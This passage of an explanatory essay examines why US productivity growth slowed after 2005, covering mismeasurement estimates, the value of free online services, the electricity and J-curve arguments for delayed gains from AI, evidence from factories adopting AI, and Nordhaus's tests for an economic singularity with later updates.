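| Percent a year | 1983–95 | 1996–2005 | 2006–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured productivity growth | 1.80 | 2.68 | 0.98 |
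| Missing growth | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Corrected growth | 2.32 | 3.16 | 1.63 |

(The productivity measure is a version of TFP, scaled to be comparable with output per hour.)

The statistics understated growth substantially in every period, but the understatement rose by only 0.17 percentage points when measured growth fell by 1.70, so the increase explains a tenth of the slowdown. More than 60 percent of the missing growth came from shops, hotels and restaurants, where national chains were spreading. The understatement in the information sector rose sharply, to 1.9 points a year, but the sector employs so few people that it added only 0.04 points to the total.

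The method requires strong assumptions, especially that businesses introduce new products by opening new establishments. Whether missing growth rose or fell over time also depends on how it is measured. When Aghion and colleagues measured market share by payroll instead of employment, missing growth rose from 0.31 to 0.73 points, enough to explain a quarter of the slowdown. When they counted new establishments immediately instead of after five years, it fell from 0.27 to 0.14.

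### What people would accept to give up free services

None of these corrections puts a value on free services. Syverson reviewed several attempts to do so. Most were based on what households paid for broadband, and the highest of these implied that the internet was worth at most $132 billion a year in 2015. Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow valued the time people spend online by what they could have earned by working instead. Syverson updated their method, valuing nearly 11 hours of leisure a day at the average after-tax wage of $21.90. The result was $842 billion a year in benefits added since 2004, by far the highest estimate he found but less than a third of the missing $2.7 trillion.

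Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers got much larger values by asking people directly. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), they asked American internet users to choose between keeping a service and giving it up for a set time in return for money. They varied the sum to see how many people would accept each offer. Some choices about Facebook were real, and the researchers paid a few randomly selected participants to stay off the site. The median user wanted about $48 to give it up for a month. The choices about broader categories were hypothetical, and the median sums for a year were $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for online maps and $322 for social media.

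Search engines alone are thus worth about twice the $8,400 a person that Syverson was looking for. This is strong evidence that GDP poorly measures what the internet does for people. But the figures measure the total value of each service in 2017, and whether they explain the slowdown depends on how much that value grew after 2004. Americans already had search engines and email in 2004, during the productivity boom. The values also can't simply be added together, because someone who has lost email would value messaging more.

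Facebook is a better test because it spread after 2004. At $48 a month, it would be worth $576 a year per person even if every American used it, or 7 percent of the $8,400 per person lost to the slowdown. In later work with Erwin Diewert and Kevin Fox, the same three researchers estimated that counting Facebook's benefits would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth. A few more services of that size would noticeably raise living standards, but offsetting the slowdown would take at least a dozen.

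Even those benefits would not be productivity in the usual sense. The experiments measure consumer surplus, the value of a product to its user beyond the price, which GDP has never included. Most households would pay far more than their water bill to keep running water, for example, but GDP counts only the bill. If economists added the surplus from phones and social media to growth after 2004, a fair comparison would require them to add the surplus from television, washing machines and antibiotics to growth in earlier decades.

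Labor productivity covers only paid work, while watching YouTube in the evening mostly uses the viewer's own time. Byrne and colleagues compare this to playing soccer with one's children, where the family buys the ball and produces the game itself. People may value such an evening highly, but it does not help employers pay higher wages or governments pay pensions. When free services help businesses, the gains can appear in the statistics. For example, if online maps let a courier deliver more parcels an hour, the extra deliveries count as output.

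### How much of the slowdown was an error

The corrections come from different studies and cover slightly different parts of the economy, so adding them gives only a rough total. The published slowdown in business productivity was 1.8 percentage points a year.

| Correction | Change in the slowdown (points a year) |
|---|---|
| Equipment and software prices, training, design and reorganization | +0.3 |
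| Imports, fracking, online shopping and internet access | −0.2 |
| New products replacing old ones | −0.2 |
| Software prices falling 5 points a year faster after 2004 | −0.1 |
| American design in phones assembled abroad, if all of Varian's $200 billion appeared after 2004 | −0.1 |
| Health care, if all price increases paid for better quality | −0.1 |

The first three nearly cancel out. The last three rest on generous assumptions, and including them brings the total to 0.4 points, or about a fifth of the slowdown. Using the payroll-based estimate for new products would raise that to about a third. Software remains the largest uncertainty, and a different treatment of unmeasured intangible capital could change the timing of growth. But to explain most of the slowdown, an error would have to be several times larger than any these studies found.

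## Why a new technology can take decades to raise productivity

Measurement errors seem to explain at most a third of the slowdown. Brynjolfsson offered another explanation for why productivity grew slowly despite impressive technology. Firms may need years to rebuild their operations around an invention before productivity rises.

Economists had earlier debated the same question about computers. In 1987 Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a remark now known as Solow's paradox. Paul David replied in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer", by comparing computers with electric motors.

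### How factories switched to electricity

Someone in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electricity that Solow made about computers. Twenty years after the invention of the light bulb, only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power. The newsletter essay *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* gives these figures from David's article.

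Most factories ran on steam or water power. A central engine turned heavy shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Managers had to put machines where the shafts could reach them, even if that meant moving materials back and forth across the building. The walls needed bracing to support the shafts, and changing the layout of one department could mean stopping the whole plant.

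When factory owners first bought electric motors, they kept most of the old system of overhead shafts. They often used "group drive", in which each motor turned a shaft for several machines. This saved some energy but left the factory much as it was. The larger gains came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines on a single floor in the order of the work, so materials moved through faster. Without overhead shafts, buildings could be lighter and cheaper, and one department could change its layout while the others kept running.

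David and Wright argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) that factories were slow to switch to electricity mainly because their old plants still worked too well to be worth replacing. Electricity also did not become much cheaper until after 1914–17, as utilities built large power stations and connected them in regional networks. In the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plants, and electricity's share of manufacturing power rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929.

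Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5 percent between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

Electricity was probably not the only cause of the 1920s productivity boom in American industry. More than a million Europeans a year had moved to the United States in the decade before 1914, but the First World War and then new laws ended this mass immigration. Industrial wages, adjusted for inflation, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, and employers began to choose workers more carefully and keep them longer. David and Wright think the boom needed both electrification and these changes in the labor market. Output per unit of capital rose in nearly every industry, and rose more in those that electrified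 faster. It should have fallen if higher wages had merely led firms to replace workers with machines.

Computers also spread slowly. They reached their long-run share of business equipment, about 5 percent, only in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. American productivity growth revived in 1995, five years after David published his comparison. His argument therefore proved more accurate than most in this debate, although he did not predict when the revival would begin or that it would end after nine years.

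### Four explanations for the AI-era paradox

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019, first circulated in 2017), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied David's reasoning to AI. The best software's error rate at labeling photographs in a standard test had fallen from over 30 percent in 2010 to 2.2 percent in 2017, compared with about 5 percent for people. Yet American productivity growth had halved. They considered four explanations.

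One possible explanation for slow productivity growth despite new technology is that hopes for the technology are false. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and in 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond by estimating the gains possible from existing technology. In 2016, 3.5 million of the 122 million Americans in private nonfarm jobs drove for a living. If self-driving vehicles allowed 1.5 million people to do the same work, 120 million workers could produce what 122 million had produced. Output per worker would rise by 1.7 percent, or 0.17 percentage points a year if the change took ten years. Software that replaced 60 percent of call-center workers would add another 0.1 percentage points a year.

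Those are large effects for two uses of AI, but annual productivity growth had fallen by 1.5 percentage points. Making up that loss would take about nine changes as large as driverless vehicles in the same decade.

Another explanation is mismeasurement, which they reject for the reasons Syverson and others had given.

A third possibility is redistribution, in which a few firms may be using AI mainly to take business from others. Two of AI's most profitable early uses were choosing online advertisements and trading financial assets, where one company's gain is often another's loss. The productivity gap between leading and average firms in the same industry had also widened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that unequal gains would still add to the total unless firms wasted nearly all of them fighting over who gets them.

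They favor the remaining explanation, implementation lags, partly because it is consistent with both technologists' optimism and the weak productivity statistics. That makes it attractive but doesn't show that it is true. The evidence for it comes mostly from earlier computers. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt had found that the productivity gains from a firm's spending on information technology grew for years and peaked after about seven years. Firms that installed large planning systems usually spent several times as much on training and redesigning work as on the hardware and software.

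Online shopping took even longer to spread. It made up 0.2 percent of American retail sales in 1999 and was only approaching 10 percent almost two decades later. Retailers had to build a new distribution network, and customers had to change their habits. In the meantime, warehouse stores and supercenters changed retail more than online shopping did.

A lag can explain why AI had not raised productivity growth by 2017, but not why growth fell around 2005, when firms were spending very little on AI. Growth most likely fell then because the burst of gains from computers and the internet had ended.

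### Predicting one decade from the last

Many forecasters expected the slow growth of the 2010s to continue. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this kind of forecast with American data from 1948 to 2016, comparing average labor productivity growth in each ten-year period with growth in the previous ten years. The best-fitting line was:

next decade's growth = 1.95 + 0.09 × last decade's growth

This equation predicts 2.06 percent growth after a decade of 1.3 percent growth, and 2.19 percent after a decade of 2.8 percent growth. Growth in the previous decade therefore makes almost no difference to the forecast, and it explains less than 1 percent of the variation. The results for TFP were similar.

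The test is less decisive than it looks because its 50 observations overlap heavily and the data contain fewer than seven separate decades. The margin of error on the 0.09 is from about −0.3 to 0.4, or from −0.5 to 0.6 with another standard method. A moderate tendency for slow decades to follow slow decades would therefore be hard to detect, and slow growth did last 22 years after 1973.

A simpler test gives a similar result. The Economic Policy Institute's *It makes no sense to 'nowcast' productivity growth* reproduces calculations by the economist Jason Furman, who used past averages to predict growth over the following five years. In nonfarm business, predictions based on the previous ten years missed by an average of 0.87 percentage points, and those based on the previous forty years missed by 0.76 points. Both errors are more than half as large as the slowdown.

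These results remove one reason for pessimism, but they don't give a reason to expect a boom. If productivity growth in one decade does little to predict growth in the next, a forecaster should expect something near the postwar average of about 2 percent a year, which is well above Gordon's 1.20 percent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argued that a second productivity boom from computers was possible by comparing them with electricity and the internal combustion engine. In the era of those earlier technologies, productivity growth was slow for about 25 years after 1890, fast in 1915–24, slow in 1924–32, and then 2.7 percent a year in 1933–40. If 1915 is lined up with 1995, the path of productivity in the computer era looks much the same as the earlier one up to the second slowdown.

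The comparison shows that a technology's gains can come in more than one wave. Its timing did not hold, because 1933 corresponds to 2013 and American growth stayed slow for the rest of the 2010s. Some of the growth after 1933 was also recovery from the Great Depression, which was at its low point that year.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) adds that official statistics miss part of what firms produce when they reorganize. During a reorganization, employees create intangible capital, meaning lasting productive assets without physical form, such as software, training and new ways of organizing work. National accounts count software and research as investment but leave out most training and reorganization. Statisticians therefore record the hours employees spend on training and reorganization but omit most of the capital those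 hours create.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make $100,000 worth of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods to redesign the production process and train their colleagues.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers reorganizing | Recorded output | Output including the new capital | Recorded output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $10.0 million | $10.0 million | $100,000 |
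| 1 | 90 | 10 | $9.0 million | $10.0 million | $90,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $9.0 million | $10.0 million | $90,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | $10.4 million | $10.4 million | $104,000 |

Recorded productivity drops by 10 percent in year 1. But if the reorganization is worth what it cost, the ten workers are producing $1 million of capital a year, and the firm's true output has not changed.

In year 3 everyone returns to making goods. The firm now has $2 million of intangible capital, which earns 20 percent a year, adding $400,000 to output. Recorded output per worker jumps by almost 16 percent. Statisticians see the same 100 workers and no new equipment, so they attribute the whole jump to TFP. But output is only 4 percent higher than in year 0, all of that gain comes from capital they did not count, and true TFP never changed. On a graph, recorded productivity dips and then climbs above its starting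 point, roughly in the shape of a J.

For the whole economy, the formula is:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (m − 1) × s × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

Here s is recorded investment in the new technology as a share of output, and m is the total value of the capital that each recorded dollar creates. If m is 10, each recorded dollar of software spending comes with $9 of unrecorded capital. Investment growth matters because unrecorded investment is output missing from the statistics, and capital growth matters because unrecorded capital is an input missing from them.

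For example, let m be 10 and s be 2 percent. While software investment grows by 8 percent a year and the stock of software by 5 percent, official figures understate TFP growth by 9 × 0.02 × 3, or 0.54 percentage points. If investment growth then drops to 3 percent while the stock still grows by 5 percent, the figures overstate TFP growth by 0.36 points. When investment and the stock grow at the same rate, the error is zero, even if firms are still investing heavily.

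Unrecorded investment can keep reducing measured growth only if it keeps rising relative to the economy. To lower measured growth by 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, it would have to rise by about 15 percent of GDP. The rise would actually have to be larger, because capital from earlier years would already be adding to recorded output.

AI spending in the 2010s was far too small for unrecorded AI investment to explain the productivity slowdown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that $107 billion of unrecorded investment could account for 2017's shortfall in GDP growth, which they put at 0.55 percentage points. Companies had invested $26–39 billion in AI in 2016, so each recorded dollar would have needed another $2.70 to $4.10 of unrecorded investment, which they thought plausible. But accounting for the same shortfall in 2018 would require unrecorded investment to be roughly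 $107 billion higher than in 2017. They agreed that AI could explain little of the slowdown before 2017.

### Estimates for research, software and hardware

Intangible capital might explain more if it included what firms built around ordinary computers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate how much of this capital there was. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, they may be paying for intangible capital that its accounts leave out.

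Each dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with about two to three dollars of market value. The researchers lacked comparable company data for software and hardware, so they assumed $10 of market value per dollar. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang had estimated almost $12 for computer capital, with a standard error of $4.

| Type of capital | Value per recorded dollar | Correction to the level of TFP around the end of 2016 | Recent investment |
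|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $2–3, estimated | Almost none | Grew at about the same rate as the capital |
| Software | $10, assumed | +18.2 percent | Grew faster than the capital |
| Computer hardware | $10, assumed | +4.4 percent | Slowed |

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson later revised these 2018 estimates. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the published version, gives a combined correction for software and hardware of 15.9 percent by the end of 2017, compared with about 22 percent implied by the first version.

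The results depend heavily on the assumed $10. If the figure were $3, each recorded dollar of software would come with $2 of unrecorded capital instead of $9, and the correction would fall from 18.2 percent to about 4 percent.

Even the larger corrections do not explain the slowdown. In the 2018 version, measured TFP growth fell from 1.63 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 percent in 2005–17, a drop of 1.23 percentage points. With intangible capital included, it fell from 2.53 to 0.85 percent, a drop of 1.68 points. Official figures understated growth in both periods, but by more during the boom, when firms were rapidly building up the intangible capital that went with their computers. The calculation assumes that each dollar of computer spending brought the same amount of unrecorded investment in both periods. If it brought more after 2004, the slowdown would look smaller.

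The J-curve is a good reason to think that the American economy had more capital than the national accounts showed, but it does not make the slowdown an illusion. So Brynjolfsson's argument about AI has to rest on benefits still to come.

### American factories that adopted AI

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, 2025) is the best test so far of whether individual firms follow a J-curve. The researchers worked with the Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021, and matched the answers to records of each plant's performance.

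AI was still uncommon in factories in 2021. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, a companion paper by McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), reports that 22.8 percent of plants used any AI that year, and most of these used little. The survey, which predates ChatGPT, covered systems that learn from data to make predictions or decisions, such as cameras that spot defective products.

Plants that used more AI were at first less productive. A plant one standard deviation above the average in AI use had 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity than an otherwise similar plant. McElheran and colleagues then tried to isolate the effect of AI itself using plants whose decision to adopt it depended on whether they had staff with the right skills. For these plants, the estimated loss was about 44 percent. The researchers do not regard that figure as typical, and the gap between the two estimates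 leaves the size of the usual loss very uncertain.

The plants also had more half-finished goods in stock, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs. Many older plants gave up structured management practices that had been working well, which explains about half of their lost productivity.

In the worked example, the firm gives up some output but gains capital of equal value, so it appears to lose only because the records omit that capital. But a plant that abandons a good way of managing its work loses output and may get nothing in return. McElheran and colleagues therefore attribute the early losses from adopting AI to real disruption as well as mismeasurement.

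Early adopters that survived went on to grow faster on average. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2 percent more growth in labor productivity between 2017 and 2021. Across firms of all ages, greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8 percent over those four years, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5 percent.

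This looks like a J-curve, but the losses are in TFP, while the gain at younger plants is in output per worker, which new robots could raise even if TFP never recovered. Leaving out firms that closed also makes the later results look better, especially if some closed because their AI projects failed. The researchers do not know when each plant adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they cannot say how long the losses usually last or whether later gains make up for them.

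### Telling a delay from a disappointment

In the worked example, recorded output would be $9 million in years 1 and 2 whether or not the new methods were going to work, so slow growth is equally consistent with a delay and a failure. The claim that the gains will come later has no deadline, so slow growth alone can never disprove it. It becomes testable when it includes predictions about particular firms and industries.

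| Observation | Benefits are delayed | The technology disappoints | Firms mainly take business from one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training and reorganization | Rises, then levels off | Falls after early projects fail | Stays high as rivals compete |
| Market value of adopters | High, and later output justifies it | Falls back | High for the winners, low for their rivals |
| Output per worker at early adopters | Dips, then overtakes similar firms | Does not overtake them | Rises at the winners |
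| Output per worker in the whole industry | Eventually rises | Does not rise | Barely changes |

Spending on intangible capital is the earliest sign of a J-curve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest a test: if investment in a technology does not bring substantial intangible capital with it, the technology is not, at that point, a general purpose technology. This could rule out a long J-curve fairly quickly. But heavy spending would show only that managers expect a payoff, and they could be wrong about that.

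Share prices have the same weakness, since they reflect what investors expect. They can also be high because a company faces little competition, which would support the redistribution explanation instead. The study behind the $10 figure offers somewhat better evidence. Companies that combined computers with a particular set of management practices were more productive than those with only one of the two, and investors valued them disproportionately highly. General enthusiasm for technology shares would not easily produce that pattern.

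The most useful evidence would come from following early adopters for longer. If industrial AI takes as long to raise productivity as earlier information technology did, factories that used it in 2017 should have reached their largest gains by about 2024, two years after McElheran and colleagues' data end. If those factories are no more productive than similar ones without AI, the lag explanation will have failed a fair test, at least for that kind of AI. Researchers would also have to check that output per worker rose across each industry as a whole, because a successful adopter may simply have taken its rivals' best customers.

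A date makes the explanation easier to test as well. Brynjolfsson has since argued that the payoff from AI began to appear in 2025.

### Whether AI can spread faster than electricity

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the delay to the time the economy needs to build enough of the new equipment and the time firms need to develop the skills and methods that go with it.

Companies should have a shorter wait for equipment with AI than they did with electricity. Utilities had to build power stations and run wires to every factory, but a company with computers and an internet connection can start using AI without installing much on its premises. Engineers can also copy what one machine learns to thousands of others, which they couldn't do with electric motors. In 2017, the self-driving cars of Waymo, a sister company of Google, drove about 25,000 miles a week on real roads and 19 million in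 simulation, and every car could benefit from what the others encountered.

The need to reorganize is harder to avoid. Online shopping also relied on software, and any retailer could open a website in 1999, but building the warehouses and delivery routes took many years. Among manufacturers, McElheran and colleagues found that AI was more common in plants that already used cloud computing and predictive analytics. Many other plants would have to modernize their data systems before adopting AI.

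New firms can avoid some of this delay, as the new factories of the 1920s did, because they have no old system to replace. This fits the better results at younger plants. How quickly AI raises productivity may therefore depend on how quickly new firms grow and old ones shrink. *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock, 2020) recommends policies that would help, such as looser occupational licensing rules and limits on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

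AI might also speed up the reorganization, because much of the work of adapting a firm to new technology is writing software, and studies have found that AI makes programmers more productive. The factory surveys cannot test this, because the AI they covered mostly made predictions and did not write programs. If language models instead follow the seven-year pattern of earlier information technology, a firm that began reorganizing around them in 2023 would see its largest gains in about 2030.

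## How slow growth became an argument against transformative AI

Brynjolfsson thought the gains from AI were delayed, but other economists concluded from the same slow productivity growth that no great transformation was coming soon. A Financial Times column, reprinted in Gulf News as *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*, reported that many economists thought sluggish growth was hardly "a precursor to a transformative economic take-off".

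William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, worked this argument out in detail in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). By "singularity" he meant a point after which improvements in computing and AI make the whole economy grow faster and faster. He modeled how that could happen, listed the signs that should appear beforehand, and concluded that it was not near. He revised the paper in 2017 and published it in a journal in 2021.

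### Doubts based on past growth

Growth theorists already had models in which knowledge helps produce more knowledge and growth speeds up forever. Nordhaus writes that economists who worked with data never took this possibility seriously. One reason was that productivity growth had not accelerated. They also objected that the models left out diminishing returns to research.

Gordon expected little from AI partly because two decades of it had produced no visible jump in productivity. A more recent example is *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, that checks the economic forecasts of Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who popularized the singularity. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year. Between 2002 and 2024 it did so only in 2004 and 2021, and the growth in 2021 was a rebound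 from the pandemic. In 2024 Kurzweil called slow productivity growth a "puzzle" and attributed it mainly to the free digital services that GDP leaves out. The essay forecasts modest gains for the typical American through 2035.

That record is good evidence against Kurzweil's economics but weaker evidence about AI itself, and the essay uses it only for the former. The essay accepts that most leading researchers expect human-level AI within about a decade, but doubts that GDP will show a dramatic effect.

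Many economists extend past growth into the future. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) describes a survey in which experts forecast growth in income per person up to 2100. Their average forecast was 2.1 percent a year, and every expert thought growth was at least 90 percent likely to average less than 5 percent. The experts were shown growth rates for 1900–2000, but the survey did not mention AI or the much slower growth of earlier centuries, so their forecasts may partly reflect the rates they were shown.

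Economists also have reasons for doubt that don't depend on productivity growth in the 2010s. Some tasks may be very hard to automate, governments may restrict AI, and customers may prefer to deal with people.

### Elasticity of substitution and the Baumol effect

Between 1940 and 2014, the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year. Nordhaus argues that this need not do much for the whole economy, because people also need food, housing and other physical things.

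The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage change in the relative quantities of two goods that people buy when the relative price changes by 1 percent. Suppose that the price of information halves compared with the price of everything else:

| Elasticity of substitution | Quantity of information bought, relative to other goods | Spending on information, relative to other goods |
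|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.68 times as much | Falls by 16 percent |
| 1 | Twice as much | Unchanged |
| 1.25 | 2.38 times as much | Rises by 19 percent |

People buy more information in every row, but spend a larger share of their money on it only if the elasticity is above one.

The economist William Baumol studied the case where the elasticity of substitution between goods is below one, which produces the Baumol effect. Nordhaus illustrates it with an economy that produces only information and handicrafts. Productivity rises fast in information and hardly at all in handicrafts, so handicrafts become relatively expensive. Because the elasticity is below one, people can't easily replace handicrafts with information, and they spend a growing share of their income on handicrafts. Growth in the whole economy then falls toward the slow rate of the handicraft sector.

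With an elasticity above one, the effect runs in reverse. Spending moves toward information, and total growth rises toward the information sector's rate. Nordhaus gives a formula for the speed of the shift:

growth of (information's share ÷ handicrafts' share) = (σ − 1) × difference in productivity growth

Here σ is the elasticity. If σ is 1.25 and productivity grows 10 percentage points a year faster in information, the ratio of the two shares rises by 2.5 percent a year. Computers made up about 2 percent of consumer spending in 2000. At this rate their share would reach 2.6 percent after ten years, which is close to what happened, but it would take more than 150 years to reach half of all spending.

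Nordhaus compared prices and spending for up to 89 categories of consumer goods and services since 1929. Over the whole period, the share of spending on the categories whose prices fell fastest declined slightly, which reduced growth by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. From 1990 to 2013 the relationship was reversed, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Changes in what consumers buy could not produce a singularity anyway, because total growth cannot exceed the growth rate of the fastest sector.

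### Why growth can accelerate without limit

Unlimited growth becomes possible when firms can replace workers with machines that are themselves a product of the economy. Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labor and "information capital", whose quality improves at a constant rate h. The growth accounting equation becomes:

growth of output = α × (growth in the amount of capital + h) + (1 − α) × growth of labor

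If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below one, the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, α, falls toward zero as capital becomes plentiful. Labor is then the bottleneck, and output per worker stops growing. If the elasticity is one, α stays constant and growth is steady. If it is above one, α rises toward one and labor matters less and less.

Once α is close to one, output is roughly proportional to the amount of capital multiplied by its quality. Firms invest a fixed fraction of output in new capital, so better capital means more output, more investment and faster growth in capital. Suppose firms invest 20 percent of output, each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, the quality of capital improves by 10 percent a year, and nothing wears out. Capital then grows by 10 percent a year and output by about 20 percent. After seven years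 quality has doubled, so each dollar of capital produces a dollar of output a year. Capital now grows by 20 percent a year and output by about 30 percent. Seven years later the rates are 40 and about 50 percent, and nothing in the model stops them from rising further.

The rate of innovation, h, stays constant in this process. Nordhaus's singularity therefore requires only machines that can replace labor easily enough and keep getting better, even if AI systems never improve themselves.

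He simulated an economy with a constant number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 percent a year. Growth "goes off the charts after about 70 years". Wages rise by 200 percent in year 80, although workers' share of total income falls toward zero.

The timing depends on the starting point. The table below uses Nordhaus's elasticity and rate of improvement. It also assumes that capital at first earns a third of income, each dollar of it produces 40 cents of output a year, firms invest 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year.

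| Year | Output growth (percent a year) | Capital's share of income (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 33 |
| 10 | 6 | 40 |
| 20 | 7 | 47 |
| 30 | 10 | 55 |
| 40 | 14 | 64 |
| 50 | 20 | 74 |
| 60 | 30 | 84 |
| 70 | 52 | 93 |

The acceleration takes decades because an elasticity of 1.25 is only slightly above one. For capital's share to rise from 40 to 80 percent, quality-adjusted capital per worker has to increase almost 7,800-fold.

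### Nordhaus's six tests

The model implies that several economic statistics should change before growth explodes. The 2017 revision tests six of these implications with American data:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above one | Estimates range from below one to about 1.25 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth accelerates | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
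| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Capital fell by 0.2 percent a year relative to output in 2000–12 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Software, research and similar assets rose from 2.8 percent in 1960 to 6.4 percent in 2012 | Positive |
| TFP accelerates outside the technology industries | No general acceleration | Negative |

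The last test checks whether a boom was missing from official statistics. If airlines used computers that were much better than the statistics showed, their output would rise faster than their recorded inputs could explain, and the difference would appear as TFP growth in air travel. Nordhaus looked for this pattern in industries whose output is fairly easy to measure. Only computer and electronics manufacturing stood out, with TFP growth of almost 8 percent a year from 1987 to 2014.

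For the two positive tests, Nordhaus estimated how long the trends would take to reach the levels associated with a singularity. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. At the recent pace, capital's share would pass that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

These dates are only rough. Capital's share rises faster as the model economy approaches the singularity, so a straight-line forecast overestimates the wait. In the example above, such a forecast made in year 10 would put the singularity about 14 years too late. A larger problem is that the American share may have risen for reasons unrelated to computers. Nordhaus mentions housing and measurement errors, and says economists do not understand the increase well enough to link it to information technology.

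The elasticity test is the most important for his theory but the least conclusive. He estimated the elasticity for 1948–2014 at 1.08 assuming technology favored neither capital nor labor, and at 0.66 allowing for a steady bias toward one of them. The first figure implies an eventual singularity, and the second implies stagnation.

The version published in 2021 also concludes that the singularity is not near, but it calls this conclusion tentative and presents the tests as a source of early warnings, according to an excerpt in *Professor Nordhaus* (2024). The set of tests changed slightly between versions. Davidson counts seven in the published paper and reports that five were negative and the other two pointed to explosive growth around 2100.

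### The tests on newer data

Nordhaus's data end in about 2015, before language models. *Tracking the economic singularity*, a project of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, follows three of Nordhaus's indicators and nine others. Its update of July 1, 2026 found "no decisive evidence of transformation".

| Evidence for a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
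| Mild | Real interest rates; computers and similar equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, labor productivity and TFP; energy use; two measures of how much spending ends up with owners of capital along the supply chain |

The pattern resembles Nordhaus's: the shares of capital and software rise, but productivity shows no clear break. The word "strong" is a little misleading. The researchers estimate each indicator's trend up to 2019, hold it flat from 2010, and ask how unusual the latest figures would be if nothing had changed since. An indicator that has kept rising slowly at its old pace can therefore count as strong evidence without any acceleration, as both indicators in the top row did. Haver Analytics, a data company, examined labor's share, the other side of the same division of income,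 up to early 2026 and concluded that the large fall many people expect from AI "hasn't happened yet".

Real interest rates are also useful evidence because they may rise before growth does. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. But many other things also affect interest rates, including government borrowing.

The Stanford researchers dropped the test that compares capital with output because they were unsure whether a singularity would raise or lower the ratio of capital to output. In the example above, each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output at first and more than $2.50 after 70 years, so the ratio falls unless statisticians fully adjust capital for quality. A falling ratio is therefore poor evidence against a singularity.

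They also left out the elasticity of substitution, which is hard to estimate regularly. A study of 16 countries over two centuries, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *Building more will boost labor's share* (2025), found that machinery replaces labor while buildings make labor more useful. A single elasticity near one for all capital could therefore hide a higher one for machines, which are more relevant to AI.

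### The argument in premises

The inference from slow growth to doubt about AI has a simple structure:

1. If transformative AI were imminent, productivity growth would already be accelerating.
2. Productivity growth is not accelerating.
3. Therefore transformative AI is not imminent.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For the 2010s, the evidence for premise 2 is strong, since measurement errors explain at most about a third of the slowdown. Most of the disagreement is about premise 1, though Nordhaus accepted something close to it. According to a summary reposted in *Economics Nobel Prize winner sees no singularity on the horizon* (C C, 2018), he reasoned that a singularity would have to follow a period in which machines replaced human labor faster and faster.

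In Nordhaus's model, whether premise 1 is true depends on how soon "imminent" is. The economy in the example reaches 20 percent growth in year 50, but by year 30 it is already growing by 10 percent a year, which would be obvious. If the real economy worked like this, the slow growth of the 2010s would be excellent evidence against a singularity before the 2030s.

The same figures are weak evidence about growth in the second half of the century. In the first decade of the example, growth rises by only about 0.13 percentage points a year. Productivity growth varies so much that economists might not recognize such a trend for a long time. Because the model starts slowly, an observer in year 0 would be wrong to conclude that growth would never take off.

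One participant in a forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, similarly argued from history that periods of acceleration tend to follow one another, so a stagnant period should push back the expected date of a singularity by at least 20 to 40 years. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that productivity growth in one decade does little to predict growth in the next, which makes such a long delay hard to justify from growth data alone.

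### A capability threshold

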